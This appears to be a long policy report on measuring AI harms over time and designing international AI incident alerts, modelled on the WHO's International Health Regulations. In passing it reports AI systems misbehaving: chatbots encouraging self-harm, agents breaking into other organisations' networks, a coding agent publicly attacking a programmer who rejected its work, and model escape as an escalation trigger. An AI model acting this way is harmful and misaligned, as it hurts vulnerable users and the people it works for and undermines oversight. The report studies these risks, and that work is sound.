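| No evidenced occurrence | None recorded | None |
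| Rare occurrence | Low | Rising |
| Rapid expansion | Any | Rising |
| Endemic unmitigated | High | Steady or falling |
| Endemic mitigated | Medium | Steady or falling |
| Rare mitigated | Low | Steady or falling |

A regulator could use the phases to set priorities, monitoring rare harms lightly and sending investigators to those that are expanding or endemic and unmitigated.

The researchers tested the method on data from California, where companies testing self-driving cars must report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year. They compared the state's collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AIID over 85 months. (The dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74 months, an error the paper does not explain.) The AIID never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

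The two series had a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Allowing for press delays of up to six months raised the correlation only to 0.199. Phases assigned to each series separately matched in 15.3% of months.

Some matches happen by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

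A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Given how often each phase appeared in each series, the series would match in 9.7% of months by chance. Kappa was therefore (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062, barely better than chance.

Some of this disagreement comes from the rules and would have occurred whatever the press reported. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in "no evidenced occurrence", a phase that the state's data never entered. The two series could match only in the other 39 months. They matched in 13 of them, compared with about eight expected by chance. The database therefore carried slightly more information than the kappa suggests, but not enough to guide a regulator.

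The rules also work poorly for rare events. The AIID averaged only 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, so any month with an incident was above average and could not count as "rare". A small change in the threshold for "high" moved 26 months between "endemic mitigated" and "endemic unmitigated", two phases that would require different responses.

Press reports can make risk appear to rise when collisions are falling. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its operations. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but measured risk in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose slightly because the story attracted so much coverage.

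The researchers also divided the AIID's incidents by California's test mileage for December 2020 to November 2024. The count was flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They suggest that increased use rather than increased danger explains the number of incidents. The evidence is thin, because chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time even if the true rate had not changed (p = 0.274). The incidents also came from several places, while the mileage came only from California. The national crash reports that Mengesha and colleagues used are better evidence that the rate fell, though they cover a later period.

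### Can experts do better?

The paper's preprint concluded that an informed panel of experts could combine the database, statistics and their own knowledge to decide which phase a harm had reached. The study had no such panel, so the researchers read the AIID's self-driving reports themselves and picked three events that they thought had changed the level of risk: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked the company's expansion there, and Cruise's withdrawal after October 2023.

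The researchers say two of these match the most important shifts in the state's collision data. The nearest shifts their statistical test found were in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months earlier. The same test, run on the AIID alone, had found two other shifts in the state's data to the exact month, February 2021 and November 2024, and the researchers' reading missed both. Their reading therefore added something to the test's results but was not clearly better than the test.

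It also depended on the assumption that no profit-seeking company would make its cars more dangerous, so the researchers attributed any change in incidents to a change in mileage. An expert who starts from this assumption cannot detect cars becoming more dangerous per mile. The researchers concede that they identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

In a fairer test, several experts would assign phases separately, without seeing the state's data. Researchers would then calculate kappa between the experts as well as between each expert and the state's record. If the experts disagreed with each other, combining their judgments in a panel would only hide the disagreement. The test would also need to include harms other than car crashes, because self-driving companies are few and well documented, while experts on chatbots or hiring software have much less information to work with.

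The version for the machine-learning conference ICML is more cautious, judging by its abstract. Abraham and colleagues now refer to an "expert reading" instead of a panel, and describe their framework as a way to structure expert judgment, not replace it. The figures for self-driving cars are the same. In the preprint, they called the phases a defensible diagnostic tool, but they now stress that statistics applied to incident databases are insufficient on their own. This summarizes the evidence better, although they still credit the expert reading with finding what the statistics missed.

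### Deepfakes and the GitHub proxy

For deepfakes, no official count exists to check against, and nobody knows how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from the AIID between March 2017 and September 2025. As a proxy for exposure, they used the number of stars (a kind of public bookmark) that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools. They halved each star's weight every two years and adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake".

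After these adjustments, risk rose in March 2022 and stayed above its earlier level for the remaining 43 months. The researchers found a lasting increase under every setting they tried, but its date varied. When they let the software divide the same series more finely, the main jump moved to January 2023, and the raw count also surged that year.

The proxy strongly affects the result. Between February and September 2025 the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most of any period, but adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the tools had gained so many stars. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had become less harmful per use or the stars had grown faster than the incidents. Stars reflect programmers' interest in free software rather than the number of fakes people make with it, and they miss anyone who uses a commercial app.

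The label also depended on judgment. Under the six-phase rules, the period after March 2022 was "endemic mitigated". The researchers used a simpler set of phases and called it "endemic unmitigated", on the grounds that nobody had shown that an outside intervention reduced the risk. A government would draw opposite conclusions from the two labels about whether its policies were working.

### Four trajectories

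Mengesha and colleagues compare only two periods and estimate only the direction of change. A constant bias cancels out in this comparison. If a source misses 90% of harms in both years, the ratio between the years is still correct.

An analyst begins with a question in a fixed form called SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The first two parts define exposure and the third defines harm, much as a case definition does. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm for each period, from official data if possible and otherwise from partial sources or experts. If the top of the experts' range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst gives no estimate. Otherwise, the analyst uses the trends in exposure and harm to assign one of four trajectories.

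| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring; safeguards may be working |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect those still at risk |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue current measures |

A trajectory doesn't measure how large a harm is. A harm that is growing quickly can still be labeled "mitigating" if exposure is growing faster.

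### Chatbots and self-harm

The researchers' main example is how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support. Incident databases were little help. The AIID had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but some of the 12 were general stories rather than single events. Including two of those stories raised the estimated number of harmful conversations in 2025 from a handful to between 10,014 and 110,025. The OECD's AIM had 77 matches in 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

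They therefore built an estimate from other sources, in three steps:

1. They estimated the number of weekly US chatbot users from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who live in the United States. The total grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied this by 0.15%, the share of weekly users whose conversations, according to OpenAI, include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
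3. They multiplied the relevant conversations by the share of replies that OpenAI had judged undesirable, which they put at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds while relevant conversations tripled, so the rate fell from 0.60 to 0.33. The researchers classify the harm as "mitigating".

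The fall in the rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's percentages. The harm estimate is exposure multiplied by those percentages, so dividing it by exposure gives them back. The 0.60 for 2024 is the 60% from the third step. OpenAI measured that 60% on deliberately challenging conversations, on which its models probably did worse than usual. It published no figure for models older than GPT-4o. It did not publish the 0.15% until October 2025, and the researchers applied it to every month of both years and to every company's chatbots.

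Other companies' chatbots may not have improved as much. Suppose ChatGPT handled two-thirds of the relevant conversations in 2025 and every other chatbot stayed at 60% all year. The combined rate would still have fallen, to about 0.42, assuming OpenAI graded its own models fairly.

Averages could also hide a worsening problem among teenagers, who are involved in most of the well-known suicide cases. Many teenagers use companion apps such as Character.AI, whose characters tend to agree with the user. The estimate has no separate data on these apps. A separate question about teenagers would be more useful to a regulator than a better overall estimate.

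Despite the large fall in the rate, the method gives "mitigating" a weight of only 58.6%, with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". It calculates these weights by repeatedly drawing random values for harm and exposure in each year. The researchers judged that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. With those ranges, exposure rises and the rate falls in about 82% of draws, and both rise in about 14%.

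The method then makes a further deduction for uncertainty about whether the rate rose or fell. It subtracts the share of draws in which the rate rises from the share in which it falls, leaving about 69%, and divides that between "mitigating" and "escalating" in proportion to their draws. The rest becomes "unclassifiable". The 58.6% therefore understates the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation, which would be about 82% if the researchers' ranges were right.

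Those ranges are rough guesses, and the software draws harm and exposure independently even though the researchers calculated one from the other. If they overestimated the number of users, they overestimated both, and the error cancels when they divide, but an error in OpenAI's percentages does not cancel. The 58.6% figure therefore gives too much weight to uncertainty about user numbers, and random draws cannot account for the possibility that one company's grading is wrong.

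### Why deliberate attacks resist the method

A rate makes most sense when risk builds up through ordinary use, as it does with miles driven. Attacks are harder to count, because attackers do not report their attempts and victims rarely report attacks that failed. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms led to data breaches. In their records from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches made up 87% of incidents at these firms in one year and 96% in the next. Attackers are very unlikely to succeed that often. More likely, the firms dealt with failed attacks themselves and did not report them.

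The count of breaches was no more reliable. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, while those across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers think the fall mainly reflects changes in who gave Verizon data, and they label the question "unclassifiable".

When the denominator is missing, an analyst can instead count all potential targets, such as all large banks or all US adults who use the internet. That number is easy to find, but it barely changes from year to year, so the rate follows the count of successful attacks. An analyst cannot tell from the rate whether people are getting better at spotting scams or criminals are attempting more of them. The rate for banks can also fall without any fall in crime, because criminals may switch to smaller firms when banks improve their defences.

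### The usage data developers would have to publish

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that governments should connect data on how AI systems are used with data on their effects and on incidents. The chatbot example shows which figures matter most. Each developer would need to publish, at least every quarter:

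- the number of users and conversations, by country, age group and model version;
- the number of conversations in each sensitive category, such as self-harm, together with the definition it used;
- the share of harmful replies in a random sample of real conversations, not only in difficult tests;
- for AI agents, the number of tasks and the tools the agents could use;
- for misuse, the number of attempts it detected and blocked as well as those it knows succeeded;
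- for each incident, the dates on which it happened, the company discovered it and the company reported it.

The dates would make nowcasts possible. Counts of blocked attempts would give a partial denominator for attacks, although a rise could also mean that detection had improved. Task counts would help to interpret events such as the Hugging Face break-in, which would imply a much higher rate if it happened in one of ten similar tests than in one of ten thousand. When a developer changes a definition, it should publish figures under both the old and new versions for a while, as health agencies do with case definitions.

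Developers who object that these figures reveal too much about their business could round them, since rounded figures would be enough to detect changes as large as a tripling. OpenAI has already published its weekly user numbers and its 0.15% estimate, but as of May 2026, Google had not released a comparable estimate for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. The share of harmful replies needs the most outside checking because developers have the most reason to make it look good. An independent team could grade part of the same random sample, with users' names removed, and publish its level of agreement (kappa) with the developer's graders.

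Even developers could not measure all exposure. They have no logs from models that people run on their own computers, and they don't know how many decisions hospitals and employers make with AI, though those organisations do. For use that nobody logs, researchers would have to survey people about which systems they had used and what had gone wrong, as the CDC did to find out how many people with diarrhoea never see a doctor.

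## Verifying reports and raising an international alert

Rates help a government judge a harm over months or years. When an outbreak could cross a border within days, other governments need a warning before anyone can calculate a rate, and someone has to check that the warning is sound. For disease, the International Health Regulations (IHR) set out who must warn whom and how fast. The 2005 version took effect in June 2007. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) reports that it applies to all 194 WHO member states.

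### How a state notifies WHO

Each state designates a national focal point, an office that WHO can contact at any hour. Suppose a hospital tells its health ministry about several patients with an unexplained fever. Hamblion's *IHR Operational Processes* says officials have 48 hours to assess such an urgent report. If they conclude that the event may be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the focal point has 24 hours to notify WHO.

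The state has to decide only whether there might be an emergency, not whether one exists. Its duty covers chemical and radioactive releases as well as infections, and applies even when the cause is unknown.

Annex 2 of the regulations contains the test that officials apply. They must always notify WHO of smallpox, SARS, wild-type polio and human influenza caused by a new subtype. For other events they answer four questions:

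1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If two answers are "yes", the state must notify WHO and then keep sending information as the event develops. Officials who know too little to answer can consult WHO without formally notifying it.

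The salmonella outbreak at the weddings would probably not qualify. Some guests may have been seriously ill, but food poisoning from a caterer is not unusual, and no other country would have reason to worry. If the caterer's supplier had exported the same chicken to three countries, the last two answers would both be "yes". The government would then have to notify WHO even if every guest had recovered.

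### Wuhan at the end of 2019

The Wuhan pneumonia cluster was notifiable under the first two questions by 31 December 2019. Seven of the 27 patients were critically ill, so the effect on health was serious, and the event was unusual because doctors could not identify the cause. Notification did not depend on whether the disease would spread abroad or lead to travel restrictions, which nobody could yet say.

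WHO's office in China learned of the cluster from a statement on the Wuhan health commission's website, not from a notification. Article 9 of the regulations allows WHO to consider unofficial reports, including news stories and information from other governments. Article 10 requires WHO to ask the state concerned to verify them. The state then has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and provide the information it has.

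China answered WHO's verification request of 1 January 2020 two days later. WHO alerted every national focal point through a confidential website on 5 January and published its first public notice the same day. Slow replies like China's are common. Hamblion reports that 66% of responses to WHO's verification requests in 2022 arrived in 24 to 48 hours, so at least a third missed the deadline.

WHO has little power over a state that does not cooperate. It can share what it knows with other governments if the risk is great enough, but it cannot enter the country, inspect a laboratory or impose a fine. Other states can supply some of the missing evidence. Article 9 requires them to tell WHO within 24 hours about infected travellers or contaminated goods that have crossed a border. On 13 January 2020, Thailand confirmed the first case outside China, in a traveller from Wuhan. This was evidence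 of spread that did not depend on Chinese officials.

WHO also screens unofficial information itself. In an average month, according to Hamblion, its staff scan 60,000 items, find about 1,000 relevant signals and record 35 new events. They post about ten of these on the confidential site and publish about five.

### One alarm for every emergency

Before declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), WHO's Director-General takes advice from an emergency committee of outside experts but makes the final decision. In July 2022 the Director-General declared mpox a PHEIC although the committee had not reached a consensus. A declaration lets him issue non-binding temporary recommendations to states on matters such as travel and trade.

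Between 2007 and 2022, WHO recorded 4,861 events under the regulations and declared seven PHEICs, about one for every 700 events. Notification therefore mainly serves to start an assessment, and very few assessments lead to a declaration.

Critics object that there is no level of alert below a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). When the emergency committee met about the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members split over whether to recommend declaring one. They asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, and the Director-General declared a PHEIC a week later. Amendments to the regulations, agreed in 2024 and in effect since September 2025, added a "pandemic emergency", but that level is above a PHEIC, so it would not have given the committee an intermediate option.

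The criticism is fair for the public alarm, but WHO can also warn governments confidentially, publish a notice, or raise its internal grade for an event and send more staff, all without raising that alarm. An intermediate alert would mainly help with events that need public attention but do not yet justify the full alarm.

More alert levels are not always better, however. The United Nations and its partner aid organisations used to rank humanitarian crises at three levels. In 2018 they replaced the levels with a single decision on whether to begin a system-wide "scale-up". That decision automatically releases money and sends senior staff, whereas a PHEIC obliges states to do very little. An alert that is either on or off is easier to defend when everyone knows what must happen once it is declared.

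Annex 2 has a different weakness. According to *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, its questions catch most of the events that matter, but also many that don't. The paper rates their positive predictive value, the share of flagged events that prove to be of international concern, as relatively low but acceptable while states report few events. It recommends defining "serious" and "unusual" more tightly and training focal point staff regularly if notifications become much more common.

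Until then, two officials who read the same report could reasonably disagree about whether an event is unusual. WHO can correct some of these differences because it receives doubtful cases from every country and assesses them in one place.

### Who travels to an outbreak

A country that has notified WHO of an outbreak may still lack the people to control it. The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which WHO set up with partner organisations in 2000, can supply them. Its members include public health institutes, laboratories, universities and aid groups. When a government asks for help, WHO tells the members which skills the country needs, and they lend specialists who might trace patients' contacts, test specimens or train local staff.

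GOARN is useful because it frees WHO from having to employ every kind of specialist all year and builds working relationships before a crisis. Members can start preparing before a government asks for help, as they could when WHO told them about the Wuhan cluster on 2 January 2020.

However, a team needs the affected state's consent. During the SARS epidemic, WHO experts arrived in Beijing in late March 2003 but had to wait for permission to visit Guangdong, where the outbreak had begun, and did not get there until early April. GOARN is therefore most useful to governments that want help and cannot manage alone.

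### When should an AI incident become an international matter?

No treaty contains an equivalent of the IHR's Annex 2 for AI. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, with a flowchart for applying it. They began with 27 possible criteria, drawn from AI laws, incident databases and the alert systems of other fields, including the IHR. They kept or merged those that were relevant to the escalation decision, had a precedent and were practical to apply with limited information.

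They dropped the question of whether someone caused the incident on purpose, which left eight criteria. Investigators can rarely answer that question early on, and the IHR apply to both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | Did an AI system help cause the event? | If not, no action |
| Scope | Does the event belong to an excluded field, such as military use? | If so, no action |
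| Immediate triggers | Did a model give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction or escape its developer's control, or did someone steal the weights of a dangerous model? | If so, escalate at once |
| Pattern | Is the event one of several with a common cause? | If so, assess them together |
| Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale? | Above the threshold, escalate |
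| Spread | Do countries need to cooperate to contain it? | Can justify an international response to less severe harm |
| Irreversibility | Will permanent harm affect other countries? | Can justify an international response to less severe harm |
| Near miss | Did the event reveal a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries share? | If so, alert |

The flowchart has three outcomes: "escalate", which means beginning an international response; "alert", which means sending information or offering support; and no action. "Alert" gives the framework the intermediate level that the emergency committee wanted in January 2020.

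Gomez and her co-authors tried the flowchart on ten incidents. Five led to escalation:

- a cyber-espionage campaign, linked to China, in which the attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code;
- mass production of sexualised images with xAI's Grok;
- psychological harm to users of several companies' chatbots;
- a set of influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence;
- a related network of websites that planted disinformation in AI training data.

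Two incidents led to an alert. In one, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where they found 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work.

The remaining three required no action. One was an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Another was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets. The third was OpenAI's alleged failure to tell the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The researchers reasoned that the chatbot might have helped someone detect the danger but had not caused the attack.

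The flowchart produces answers, but these results don't show whether they are right. The same team designed it, chose the incidents and assigned the outcomes, with no independent verdict for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge some steps differently and recommend exercises with a wider group. Officials from several countries could assess the same incidents separately to test whether their governments would agree, before an urgent decision is needed.

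### Grok under both tests

At the peak of the Grok incident, users were creating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, some of them children. Thousands of users took part without coordinating. Gomez and her colleagues list the outcome as "escalate", and a plain reading of their criteria leads to that outcome as follows.

Grok made the images, so AI helped cause the harm, and a consumer product is in scope. None of the immediate triggers applies, because nobody sought a weapon, stole the model or lost control of it. The pattern criterion then matters most. All the images came from one tool with the same weakness, so the assessor combines them and judges the total harm, even though local police might treat each user's images as a separate offence.

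The assessor has to decide how severe that harm is, and the framework gives less help with this. Gomez and her co-authors point out that current severity scales lack adequate categories for psychological harm and don't adjust for victims who are children. Even if the assessor set the severity too low, the later criteria could still justify an international response, because people in many countries could use Grok and copy its images, and nobody can be sure of deleting every copy.

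The questions in Annex 2 need only small changes to fit this case. Instead of asking about travel or trade restrictions, an official could ask whether other countries were likely to block the service. The harm is serious, its scale is unexpected, and it crosses borders, so three of the answers are clearly "yes". That is more than enough, and the official does not need a severity scale to reach those answers.

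The AI framework's longer flowchart has to do more than Annex 2 because nobody would check its result. A state that answers Annex 2's questions passes the event to WHO, which makes its own assessment, and the Director-General makes the final decision. The AI framework covers every step from a first report to an international response, and Gomez and her colleagues leave open which institution would apply it. If such an institution existed, governments could use a short, sensitive test to decide when to notify it and leave the harder criteria to its staff.

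A bigger difference is that Annex 2 applies to events of unknown cause, while the AI flowchart starts with a question about the cause. The researchers excluded the ricin plot because AI's role was unconfirmed. If a chatbot had helped, that would be the wrong result, since help with a chemical or biological weapon is one of the immediate triggers. An "alert" for dangerous events in which AI may have played a part would be closer to how the IHR work.

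### Rules that miss incidents

Gomez and her co-authors also compared their criteria with the EU AI Act, the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. In the first version of their paper, they named three kinds of rule that would miss incidents, and they added a fourth in a later version. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) summarises the first version for general readers.

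Some rules apply only after someone confirms harm. A developer can tell that someone has stolen its model's weights but cannot track what the thief does with them. By the time anyone confirms an injury, it may be too late to prevent others. The researchers therefore propose that governments act on certain events as soon as they are discovered.

Other rules treat each incident separately, so a hundred small harms with the same cause never reach the threshold. Health agencies avoid this mistake with food poisoning by giving more weight to a few mild cases that share a caterer than to one severe case alone. An AI agency could do the same, but only if companies described their incidents in the same terms and shared the data.

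Some thresholds also require legal judgments that can't be made under pressure. Deciding whether an AI system has infringed EU "obligations" that protect fundamental rights could take a court months. The researchers suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand. Annex 2's terms are not measurable either, but vague terms do less harm when a central body reviews doubtful cases.

The rules in the fourth group, added later, cover events with a beginning, and some harms don't have one. OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single day's figure would count as an incident. Regulators would have to agree on a normal level and require a report when the figure rose well above it, as health agencies do with seasonal influenza. They would need regular usage data, which developers do not yet publish. The level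 they call normal could also still be far too high.

### The institutes and the US–China channel

Two international arrangements come closest to an alert system for AI. The older began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and connects institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members met in Seoul in July 2026 to compare ways of testing AI agents and completed their first guidance on good practice.

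The network works on how to test models and does not warn governments of incidents. It resembles a group of laboratories that agree on how to run a test. An alert system needs that agreement, because countries that measure a danger differently will argue about whether it exists. But China is not a member, so some of the most capable developers are outside the network.

The United States and China have tried to create a direct channel of their own. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the effort to a 2023 meeting in California. Talks in Switzerland the next year went badly. American delegates wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese side treated it as theoretical and turned to US export controls. That November, the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency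 channel revived in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals with its hacking ability.

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House refers to "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while China's State Council refers to "AI incidents". The two terms may mean the same thing, but neither government has defined either one. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* noted that the governments had not explained how the channel would work or which agencies would use it.

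US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would let each country alert the other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

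| Function | WHO and the IHR | Network of AI institutes | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | Within 24 hours of assessing an event | None | None announced |
| Right to ask for verification | Yes; the state must reply within 24 hours | None | None announced |
| Response team | GOARN, with the state's consent | None | None announced |
| Authority to declare an alert | WHO's Director-General | None | None; each side can only warn the other |

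The channel could still be valuable. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick message might persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident rather than an attack. That would require a reliable telephone line and people who trust each other enough to use it, not an international organisation. But Washington and Beijing would have no duty to tell anyone else about the incident.

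Cybersecurity has something closer to GOARN. The EU connects its members' national computer security response teams, which help organisations deal with attacks. They could help contain an AI agent that had broken into a network, though they may know little about why it behaved as it did. No comparable teams exist for psychological harm or faulty medical advice.

### States and companies

WHO deals with states, but the evidence about an AI incident is mostly in a company's logs. An AI treaty that worked the same way might therefore require governments to report information they do not have.

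Governments don't start out with the evidence about disease either. The IHR work only because national laws require doctors and laboratories to report it. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks that for the new channel, the United States and China would likewise first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

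International alerts that relied on the existing laws would be slow. If a California developer used its full 15 days and the federal government then took the 48 hours and 24 hours that the IHR allow, another country might not hear about an incident for 18 days, even if the state office passed the report to Washington at once. Under California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, the total would be about four days.

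The objection is stronger for verification. Thailand could test a traveller from Wuhan in its own laboratory. A country harmed by an AI agent can examine its own computers, but the model and the record of its instructions are usually elsewhere. VOA reports, for example, that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Under a rule like Article 9, Australia could report this to an international body, which would ask the United States to verify it. The US government could answer properly only if it had the power to obtain OpenAI's records. The EU has given its AI Office such powers over general-purpose models, including the power to request information and test the models itself.

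Companies also do not always have the evidence. The Russian campaigns in the ten-incident test left no sign in any developer's systems, and were found by intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors. An alert body would have missed them if it heard only from companies, but could have started asking questions if it were free to use unofficial sources, as WHO is.

Gomez and her colleagues describe a related problem in which the evidence is divided. A developer may see only the dangerous event, while a hospital or police force sees only the harm that follows. If they are in different countries, an international body could match one country's report of stolen weights with the other's report of an attack, which neither government could do alone.

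An international body for AI incidents could accept reports directly from companies, victims and researchers, instead of relying on governments to pass on everything. It could then ask the state where the developer is based to verify them, as WHO already does with rumours of outbreaks. The state would keep its role, but an investigation could start even if it stayed silent.

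## Incentives to conceal or delay

A state or company that stays silent about an outbreak or an AI incident usually has something to lose by reporting it. Reporting costs it trade or customers at once, while concealment costs it more, but only if someone finds out. If it considers only its own losses, it will report when

cost of reporting < probability of discovery × cost of being found out

Suppose an AI company learns that one of its agents has copied files from another firm's network. Reporting this would cost $10 million in legal claims and lost customers. If the company concealed it and someone found out, those losses plus the damage to its reputation would total $30 million. The company puts the chance of discovery at 20%, so it expects concealment to cost $6 million on average, and it stays silent. The table shows how different policies would change that choice.

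| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 20% × $30 million = $6 million | Conceal |
| Outside detection raises the chance of discovery to 50% | $10 million | 50% × $30 million = $15 million | Report |
| Legal protection halves the cost of reporting | $5 million | 20% × $30 million = $6 million | Report |
| A $25 million fine for concealment | $10 million | 20% × $55 million = $11 million | Report |
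| A $1 million fine for concealment | $10 million | 20% × $31 million = $6.2 million | Conceal |

The smaller fine is California's maximum for one violation of SB 53, and it barely affects the result. The EU's maximum for general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, which would outweigh everything else in the table. But a company pays a fine only if it is caught. If the chance of discovery were 5%, the fine in this example would have to exceed $170 million for the company to prefer reporting.

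Protecting staff who speak out deters concealment by making discovery more likely. If ten employees know about the copied files and each has an independent 5% chance of telling someone outside, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Concealment then costs the company $12 million on average, so it reports the incident.

The model assumes that the company already knows about the incident. A company that would conceal whatever it found has little reason to look, and a law that punishes only the concealment of known incidents can encourage companies to avoid finding out. The model also leaves out delay, which is often more tempting than permanent silence. If the chance of discovery is 5% a week, a company can wait four weeks with only a 19% chance that someone else reveals the incident first. By then it may have repaired the fault and prepared a better explanation.

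### Trade sanctions and medical help

A government that reports an outbreak may lose trade, but it may also receive help. Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, modelled this choice as a game between a country, its trading partners and WHO. In the simplest version, from a 2007 draft titled *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, a country that has found an outbreak reports it if

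cost of sanctions ≤ (risk of an epidemic without help − risk with help) × cost of an epidemic

Suppose an epidemic would cost a country $2 billion and WHO's help would cut the risk of one from 30% to 10%. That help is worth $400 million, so the government reports an outbreak only if it expects to lose no more than that in trade. Real losses can be larger. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned Peruvian food, and the country lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in illness and lost work.

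In this model, subsidies for surveillance do not give a country more reason to report an outbreak, because the government decides whether to report only after its laboratories have found it. Trading partners also restrict trade more than they should, because they weigh the risk of infection against their own losses from reduced trade and ignore the reporting country's losses.

The 2011 paper also concluded that trading partners' suspicion of an undetected outbreak encourages reporting. If they already restrict trade because of that suspicion, the country has less to lose by admitting an outbreak. Better diagnostic tests may have the opposite effect, because trading partners who trust a positive result will impose heavier sanctions when a country reports one and worry less about a country that reports nothing. The paper concluded that informal surveillance, such as monitoring rumours, is less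 likely to discourage disclosure, partly because rumours reach other countries whatever the government decides.

The basic model covers a single outbreak, but governments deal with the same neighbours for decades. If a government has reported promptly before, others may believe it when it says an outbreak is over. The equation leaves out this reason to report.

### Do governments respond to these incentives?

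*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tests the idea on meningitis reports from 54 African countries. In 1988, after an outbreak linked to the Hajj, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine was expensive for many of them, and governments may have feared that reporting meningitis would lead to stricter checks on their citizens. The incentive reversed in 1996, when WHO and its partners began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show their cases had passed an epidemic threshold.

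Reporting changed as expected after both policies. After the Saudi rule, an additional 5% of the countries stopped reporting meningitis each year, compared with the earlier trend. Once countries could get vaccine by reporting the disease, an additional 6.2% began reporting each year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar changes. But measured against the measles trend, the fall in meningitis reporting after 1988 is smaller and only weakly significant, so the evidence is stronger for the effect of the vaccine supply.

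The countries that stopped reporting were mostly outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks. A country that normally had a few cases could claim to have none more plausibly than a country inside the belt could. The researchers acknowledge that an observational study cannot prove the cause, and that WHO also standardised reporting methods when the vaccine scheme began. But better methods should have helped most inside the belt, and reporting rose more outside it.

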